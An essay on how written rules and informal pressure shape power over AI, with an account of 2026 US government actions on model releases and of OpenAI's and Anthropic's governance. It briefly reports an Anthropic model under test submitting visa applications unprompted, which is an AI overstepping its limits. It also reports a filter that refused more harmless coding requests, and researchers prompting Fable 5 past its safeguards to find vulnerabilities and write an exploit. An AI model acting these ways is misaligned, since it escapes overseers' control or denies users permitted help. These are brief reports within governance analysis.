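# Formal and informal authority over AI: when written rules check power and when they entrench it

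## What informal authority is, and what changes when it is written down

Informal authority is the ability to get one's decisions followed without a written right to make them. Formal authority is a right to make decisions, granted by a law, charter, contract or published procedure. Some control over advanced AI comes from statutes and company charters, and a good deal comes from phone calls, reputations and promises that no court would enforce. Codification turns an unwritten practice into a written rule. Its supporters usually expect it to restrain the people who hold power over AI, but it can also give those people a recognized right to power they previously held only because others went along.

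Suppose a laboratory builds frontier models, AI models that are the most capable of their time or close to it. On paper, the chief executive decides when to release a model, and the chief scientist has no say. But for six years, every time the chief scientist has told a release meeting that a model isn't ready, the release has been delayed. New managers learn this within a few months, but a journalist or government official would struggle to learn it at all. Then the board adopts a bylaw that no model can be released without the chief scientist's written consent.

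The veto now belongs to the job. If the chief scientist resigns, the successor gets it immediately, even if nobody respects the successor and the chief executive picked them for being agreeable. Anyone with access to the bylaws can see who holds the veto, though in a private company that may be only the directors and shareholders. When the veto was a habit, colleagues might have stopped deferring after two or three bad calls, but now the chief scientist can be stripped of it only if the board amends the bylaw or somebody dismisses them. The veto's security therefore depends largely on the laboratory's amendment rule (the rule on who may change the other rules, and by what majority or process), which had no bearing on it before.

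### Formal and real authority

A chief executive with every right to ship a model may still wait for a subordinate's recommendation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this kind of deference by who has the relevant information. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate learns them, she approves whatever he recommends, because his favorite is on average better for her than doing nothing. In those cases he has real authority without formal authority.

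Write E for the probability that the superior becomes informed and e for the probability that the subordinate does. B is what her favorite project is worth to her, and α is the fraction of B she can expect when he gets his favorite instead. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigating, her expected payoff when she holds the formal right is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and when he holds it, so that she cannot overrule him, it is

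eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Subtracting the lower expression from the upper one leaves Ee(1 − α)B. For given levels of effort, then, the formal right matters only when the superior and the subordinate are both informed, and only to the extent that they want different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superior is informed 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent. If the superior holds the right, the subordinate's recommendation still settles 72 percent of decisions. Giving the subordinate the right raises that to 90 percent, so the transfer changes who settles only 18 percent of decisions.

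Aghion and Tirole show, however, that effort changes once a superior can no longer overrule a subordinate. The subordinate investigates more and the superior investigates less. In the invented laboratory, the bylaw would probably make the chief scientist's reviews more thorough and leave the chief executive less able to judge their quality.

Several ordinary conditions raise a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. An overloaded superior has less attention for each decision. Urgency also matters, because in Aghion and Tirole's model the superior checks less carefully when a product's life is shorter. Late involvement has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. A government official who first hears of a frontier model a week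 before its launch is in much the same position.

Deference can have sources other than information. A perfectly informed chief executive might still delay the release if half the research staff would leave along with the chief scientist. The model does not cover that case, but the chief scientist still has informal authority in it.

### Written rules and the rules people follow

Rules-in-form are the rules as written, whether or not anybody follows them, while rules-in-use are the rules people follow and enforce, written or not. Both terms are common in research on commons such as fisheries and irrigation systems, especially Elinor Ostrom's. Before the bylaw, the invented laboratory's rule-in-form was that the chief executive decided, but its rule-in-use let the chief scientist refuse. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a score, so far untested, for such gaps in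 companies that hand decisions to AI agents.

Helmke and Levitsky define an informal institution as a socially shared rule, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels (*Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, working paper 2003, journal version 2004). Formal institutions are openly codified rules that reach people through channels widely accepted as official. The working paper borrows an example from the political scientist Daniel Brinks to separate informal institutions from mere habits. People take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they take off their hats in church because of a social norm, so only the hat involves an informal institution. Since an informal institution has to be enforced, the chief scientist's veto was one only if a manager who shipped anyway would have faced some penalty.

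Helmke and Levitsky then sort informal institutions by two questions. The first is whether the formal rules are effective, meaning that people routinely comply with them and enforce them. The second is whether the people who rely on the informal rule want a result compatible with what the formal rules would produce. The answers give four possible relations between formal and informal rules. The AI examples below are invented.

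| Relation | Formal rules | Aims | Helmke and Levitsky's example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary | Effective | Compatible | US Senate customs of courtesy and specialization, which help the chamber function | A safety policy requires a test report, and by custom the most experienced evaluator reads every draft |
| Accommodating | Effective | Conflicting | Chilean coalition leaders shared power informally under a constitution they could not change | A law requires notice before any "release", and officials let companies treat previews for chosen customers as something else |
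| Competing | Ineffective | Conflicting | Ghanaian civil servants felt bound to give jobs and favors to kin, against bureaucratic rules | Any engineer may halt a training run on paper, but engineers who do so stop getting promoted |
| Substitutive | Ineffective | Compatible | Mexican parties settled election disputes by gentleman's agreement while electoral courts lacked credibility | An official incident-reporting office never gets any staff, so safety leads at rival companies phone each other |

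Real cases are harder to classify as formal or informal. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, notes that public bodies have often adopted generative AI from the bottom up, and that internal guidance has multiplied without a stable statutory settlement. Guidance that a ministry issues through official channels is already formal in Helmke and Levitsky's sense, but the habits of the office that receives it are informal and could complement or compete with that guidance.

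The effect of a new written rule depends on which cell of the table it falls in. Where formal rules already work, changing their wording changes behavior. For example, when the US House of Representatives adopted a bill of rights for its subcommittees in 1974, the new rules overrode older informal committee structures. Where formal rules don't work, Helmke and Levitsky expect informal ones to give way when enforcement improves. The Mexican agreements were a "way station" until the courts became credible. Similarly, restating engineers' right to halt a training run in firmer language would do little for an engineer if the manager annoyed by the halt still controls promotions.

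### Legibility

Legibility, as it applies to power over AI, is how far an outsider can see who decides, by what rule and on what grounds. The word comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the opposite case, in which a state tries to see the people and resources it governs. His Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives the example of a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Locals manage with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher would not, because several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. On state maps, the road is Route 77.

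The central case in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber revenue the crown's forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of nails, color-coded for five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the volume of a standard tree of each size and produced tables that foresters could use to estimate the yield of a whole forest. Foresters then remade the forests to fit the tables, clearing the underbrush and planting single species in straight rows, most often Norway spruce.

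The state gained a great deal from this. The plantations reversed a decline in the domestic wood supply and steadied revenue, and crews with little experience could manage them by following a few standard rules. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had given them, none of which appeared in the tables. Timber production eventually fell too, but a crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, so the damage became obvious only after the second planting. Scott quotes a forestry account that puts the loss at 20 to 30 percent.

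A reviewer in the London Review of Books found Scott's explanation of such failures compelling but complained that Scott was in "storytelling mode" and seemed unaware of its biases. The complaint is fair in that a book about failed schemes can't be used to estimate how often simplification fails. The forest is still good evidence of how it can fail. Officials recorded what they needed, reshaped the forest to fit their records, and destroyed things they had never counted. Written criteria for releasing an AI model could go wrong in the same way, because they will tend to list what can be measured, and a chief scientist's unease about a model that passes every test is easy to leave out.

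Some people also benefit from keeping things unwritten. In *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong describes how the emperor Justinian complained in 542 that powerful individuals were diverting soldiers to their private business. Great landlords used such men to intimidate people on their estates. A tenant named Anoup was not a slave, but he called himself one when he begged his landlord, Flavius Apion, for mercy after his cattle died and he fell into debt. Justinian could not see what happened on the estates well enough to stop it, and Flavius Apion had also headed Justinian's own bureaucracy. Scott grants part of the point in his Cato Unbound essay, where he writes that local elites actively kept their societies opaque to resist demands from above.

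An outsider trying to find out who controls a frontier model is closer to Justinian's position than to the forester's, because the people hidden from view are the powerful ones. This makes the case for legibility stronger in AI than in Scott's villages, but a written procedure may still capture only the parts of good judgment that can be counted.

### Rules and standards

How much an outsider can learn from a written text depends partly on when the text gets its content. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses this timing to distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an agency gives a standard its content afterward, when it judges what somebody did. A speed limit of 55 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also stresses that level of detail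 is a separate matter, since a rule can be crude or intricate, and so can the test a judge applies under a standard.

The choice between a rule and a standard is partly a choice about who works out what conduct is acceptable. The drafters of a rule decide this once, in advance, whereas a standard leaves everyone subject to it to predict what an adjudicator will decide in each case. Rules are therefore most useful for conduct that recurs often in similar form. A new frontier model may have abilities that nobody listed beforehand, which pushes drafters toward phrases like "unreasonable risk". Whoever later applies the phrase then holds much of the real authority, and writing the standard down may have shifted very little of that authority.

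The laboratory's bylaw specifies who must consent but not on what grounds. An outsider can tell who decides, but has no basis for arguing that a particular consent was wrong. A different bylaw might bar the release of any model that scores above a fixed mark on a test of how much it helps with making pathogens. Outsiders could check compliance if they could see the scores, but the rule would miss every danger the test doesn't measure.

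### Publishing, binding and entrenching

People who call for "formalizing" AI governance may want a practice published, made binding, or made hard to change, and they can get any of these without the others. A company that describes its release process in a blog post has published the practice but isn't bound to follow it. A confidential contract between a company and a government can bind both without the public knowing about it. Bylaws can bind a chief executive and still be easy to change, if the board can rewrite them at its next meeting.

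Economists disagree about how far anything inside an organization can bind the people at the top. Aghion and Tirole allow for an employee whose contract grants an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume instead that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and delegated authority is a promise that lasts as long as the boss finds it worth keeping. The first description fits the chief scientist if someone outside the chain of command, such as a court, would step in if the board ignored its own bylaw. Otherwise the bylaw is still a promise of the kind Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe, though a better-documented one.

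Entrenchment means making a rule or someone's hold on power harder to change, and it comes in degrees. Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation helps explain them. A superior can take a decision back, but only with difficulty, as a legislature can remove a president only through impeachment. She will do it when the stakes are high enough to justify the difficulty, and otherwise put up with decisions she dislikes. Making decisions harder to take back protects a chief scientist from a chief executive in a hurry, whether the scientist is careful or careless. Theories of capture extend this concern about protecting the wrong people to rules and regulators that come to serve those they should restrain.

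It is therefore useful to ask whether writing a rule down makes it easier or harder than before for outsiders to see who decides, contest the decision, and replace the decider. To see who decides, outsiders need the decider's name and the grounds for the decision. To contest a decision, an affected party must be able to get it reversed in practice, so a complaints form doesn't count if nobody who reads it has that power. How easily the decider can be replaced depends on who can remove them or amend the rule, and how many of those people have to agree. The laboratory's new bylaw makes the decider easier to see if the board publishes it, but it gives nobody outside a way to contest a release. Colleagues can no longer end the veto by ignoring it, while shareholders who can elect a new board now have a written rule they can get changed.

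## How the US government came to control AI releases without a law

Congress has never passed a law requiring AI developers to get permission before they release a model. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two best models and OpenAI held back its newest one because federal officials wanted them to. By July, both companies had waited for government approval before a wide release. When developers wait for official approval that no law requires, it is usually called de facto licensing. This arrangement took about three months to form, and the mix of legal power and informal pressure behind it changed at almost every step.

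### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models that companies choose to share. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Commerce announced further agreements in 2026.

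None of this gave CAISI the power to stop a release. Companies presumably took part because they found expert testing useful and wanted goodwill in Washington. The office was also weak, with a budget of $15 million when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it needed $84 million a year, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company chose to restrict access to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic then tried to let more companies in, the White House reportedly blocked the expansion on national security grounds. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's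 GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the UK government, but officials did not give its expansion the same scrutiny.

The legal basis for blocking the expansion is unclear. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled export, and CAISI's agreements were voluntary. Anthropic had reasons to comply anyway. It was already limiting the model by choice, and a separate dispute with the Pentagon made another fight with the government unattractive.

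### The order that phone calls stopped

Officials from several agencies then spent weeks drafting an executive order that would put early government access to models in writing. Under the draft, a developer could volunteer its most advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. On May 20 the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already on planes.

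David Sacks had called President Trump that morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still attended briefings on the order. He had reportedly said at the time that he wouldn't oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop competing models, made similar calls. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who told reporters that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

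No rule gave the three callers a say. Only Trump had the formal authority to sign the order, and their influence depended entirely on his willingness to listen. How much they affected his decision is uncertain, because he was reportedly not keen on the order to begin with. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The weeks of interagency negotiation gave the participants no protection against a call they didn't know about.

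### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. A source told Axios that Sacks had got the testing window cut from 90 days to 30, while some others had wanted to make testing mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

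Under Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which new models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Other officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it.

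Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had also pushed for a disclaimer. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it doesn't forbid them to use a power they get from somewhere else, and section 5(a) expressly preserves each agency's existing legal authority. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that thought officials were running a licensing system in breach of the disclaimer could not sue on that basis.

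So the order created no new legal power over developers and no new legal protection for them from the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found a power outside the order.

### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

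At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying the company needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no specifics about the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

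This time, officials claimed a binding legal power. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a license. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, as Just Security observed in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

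The legal theory had at least two weaknesses. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for barring Canadian civilians. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally be an export, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the source code or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets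 out this history.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival laboratory could distill the model, by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay (2026), points out that the regulations don't count showing someone the runnable version of a program as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see, then, why the mere possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

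I would not put much weight on these arguments as an explanation of what happened next, since Anthropic never tested them in court.

The company complied the same day but disputed the government's reasoning. Its best models would have stayed off throughout any litigation, so negotiating was quicker even if the company would eventually have won.

The negotiation took 18 days. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious safeguard failures, staff and computing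 power for joint research, and help with a shared voluntary standard. DW reported that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, tied the lifting of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to detect security risks and cooperate with the government. The cooperation that replaced the license requirement had no end date.

It is hard to judge whether the danger justified any of this. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit, but it is an interested party. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He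 also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the rules for "is informed" letters didn't require it.

### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 companies.

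Nothing in the executive order or any statute required this, and the voluntary framework didn't exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it objected to this kind of access process as a long-term default, but agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Commerce use a single letter to take a competitor's models off the market.

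Accounts differ on who was deciding. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (quoted in Adam Conner, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Center for American Progress, 2026). The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. A company waiting for an answer will treat "we have no objection" as approval, even though the official who says it can truthfully deny having approved anything.

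Kessler came closest to explaining how the government could enforce its requests. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether it could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary pathway in the June order.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

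The administration finished the voluntary framework by August 3 and discussed it with the industry at the White House the next day. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public couldn't learn which models it covered or what its thresholds were. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to the text and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

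Codification usually makes power easier to see, but here it did so only for those who took part. Large developers, which had previously been guessing too, could now plan around a written procedure that small developers still had to guess at. The legal position had not changed, since the framework rested on an order that disclaimed any licensing power, and Kessler's tools were still available.

### The September accord

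On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a public accord on AI safety. Each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord had no dates and no penalties for breaking it, and no court or agency was responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding".

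The administration did create a task force to follow it up, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on October 15, after its leaders had issued this warning. The meeting started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, but the members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

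On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House published the list the same evening. Stan (2026) noted on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

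The dates make the accord a little firmer, because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company says it has hired an auditor. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the published list doesn't specify what an auditor must examine or who can read the findings. The accord is nearly the opposite of the June directive, which bound Anthropic immediately and which the government never meant the public to read.

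### Did voluntary review harden into licensing?

Sacks reportedly told Trump in a call in May that voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. The first prediction seems to have been right. Within seven weeks of the call, OpenAI had delayed a launch at the government's request and then waited for approval.

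The mechanism was different from the one Sacks feared, though. The White House was already limiting access to Mythos Preview before the order existed. Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law that predated the order, so he could have sent it even if Trump had signed nothing in June. OpenAI's delay came before the framework was finished. The order contributed a definition of good behavior, which Kessler used when he described what would happen to companies that strayed from the pathway. The order did harden in that sense, but the pressure on companies came from outside its procedure. Sacks's second prediction, about a future administration, is still untested.

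Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote their reply to Sacks in May, when the order had been shelved. They accepted that a 90-day window was a real drawback and that letting officials help choose trusted partners through a classified test would give those officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". But they argued that blocking the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms they set case by case, until some emergency produced an improvised overreaction. The events of June support their prediction of improvisation, but not their hope for the order. Trump had signed it by the time Commerce sent its letter, but because it bound no one, it couldn't displace back channels and did nothing to prevent the letter. They also said that stability would have to come from Congress, and that part of their argument has held up better.

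Conner agrees with Sacks that a licensing system now exists, and objects mainly to its lack of public rules. He thinks several steps together created it, and that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. He gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. His case against the secrecy is stronger than his case that every frontier release now needs permission, because the evidence for a general system is mostly what happened to two companies in June and July. Since then, the framework's secrecy has made it hard to tell whether other developers wait for approval.

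The administration's defense is that AI changes faster than rules can. Trump presented the June order as a way to get the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly without "overly burdensome regulation". Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The argument has some merit. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 came out, and two weeks later it could restore access for a list of trusted partners without amending a regulation. A statute written in 2025 would probably have had the wrong thresholds for a model like Mythos.

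Even Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic said on the day it switched off its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Most of the delay the administration wants to avoid comes from requirements that apply before officials act. Publishing reasons a week later, or letting a judge examine them, would have caused very little delay in June.

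### What outsiders could see and appeal

The table takes the position of someone outside the government and the companies it was dealing with.

| Stage | What an outsider could see | What an outsider could appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | That they existed, with no guarantee of seeing test results | Nothing, since CAISI made no binding decisions |
| Mythos Preview, April–May | Press reports that the White House had blocked wider access | No published decision to challenge |
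| Cancelled order, May 21 | A leaked draft, Trump's remarks and accounts of the calls | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | The full text, without the classified NSA threshold | Nothing under the order, because of section 5(c) |
| Export-control directive, June 12–30 | Anthropic's statement that day, and the letter once Bloomberg published it on June 16 | The directive itself, in federal court |
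| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | That the government had asked for it | No formal decision, since the White House denied making one |
| Framework, August | That it existed and which large companies had discussed it | No public procedure |
| Accord and deadlines, September–December | The signatories, commitments and dates | Nothing enforceable |

Only the harshest measure, the Commerce directive, could be challenged in court, because it was a formal order that a judge could review. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have it thrown out, The Next Web (2026) reported. A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 that week but wasn't among the 20 partners would have had no order to challenge. OpenAI could say it was following a government request, and the government could say the release was OpenAI's decision. Even Legion had little time to pursue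 its case, since Commerce lifted the controls a week after it sued.

A rival developer had no way to check whether officials treated its model as they had treated a competitor's. It could learn from the executive order that a threshold existed, but the NSA had classified the test and the White House had kept the framework private. The uneven handling of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring suggests that it was reasonable to worry about unequal treatment.

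Citizens had to rely mostly on journalists and Congress. House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with questions about the directive, and several senators later asked about the framework. At a hearing about his budget, Kessler admitted that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that companies outside the voluntary pathway could expect his bureau to use its tools.

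## Who decides inside AI companies, and whose instructions the models follow

When officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model in June 2026, OpenAI's management answered for the company. Who can speak for a company depends partly on charters and contracts, which the leading developers have rewritten since 2023. It also depends on employees and investors, who can sometimes overturn a decision without a written right to.

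### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. No investor had a seat, so even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the dismissal.

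Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty, because a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion could easily have collapsed. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

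The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the board's formal authority was never really in doubt. Someone who had studied the corporate documents a week earlier would have known who could dismiss the chief executive, but would not have predicted that Altman would return.

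This was only partly a failure of accountability, because the staff's threat to resign was the one check on the nonprofit's directors that worked. The directors chose their own successors, and they gave the staff almost no explanation for a decision that put everyone's work at risk. But the threat also served a popular chief executive, and the same employees might have done nothing for an unpopular one who was right.

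### What the attorneys general got in writing

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a position to object. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

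Both officials agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan, in return for commitments. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets its board alone appoint and remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the corporation to get the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or gives other shareholders a vote on directors.

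The most specific power went to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings and receives whatever information its directors get. This access to information may matter as much as the power to halt releases, because on Aghion and Tirole's account of authority, a committee that first heard about a model just before launch would approve nearly everything.

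The arrangement is now harder to change. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. But the memorandum doesn't expressly allow the attorney general to veto these changes, and the nonprofit's board may still give up its special shares. Employees and users aren't parties to the memorandum, so if they believe OpenAI has broken a commitment, they would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

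Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. The memorandum requires only the committee's chair and one other director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone, so everyone else can sit on both boards. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board overruled the head of the business, but the board backed down after staff threatened to leave. Nothing in the new documents stops staff from making that threat again. The documents mainly make it harder for a defeated board to sign away the nonprofit's powers quietly afterward.

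### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company describes the Trust as an independent group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In 2023 it created a class of stock that only the Trust can hold and that entitles the Trust to elect a growing number of directors. It added new classes of stock when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table combines Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with details from the final prospectus reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

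| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote, shared among all of them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
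| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The co-founders gained from this. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and holders of voting preferred stock elected one (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders now decide all three seats through a single share. Selling more Class A stock won't dilute that power (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If no majority of the remaining founders agrees on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders already had great influence from building and running the company, and they now also have a formal right that other shareholders cannot outvote.

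On paper, the Trust still chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, which gave Trust appointees their first majority after a wait of almost three years. They lost it within weeks, when Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned in May. The Trust had not replaced him by early October, loops found, which left three Trust appointees and three other directors on a board where the chief executive could break ties. The vacancy may have changed nothing, because directors don't necessarily vote according to who appointed them.

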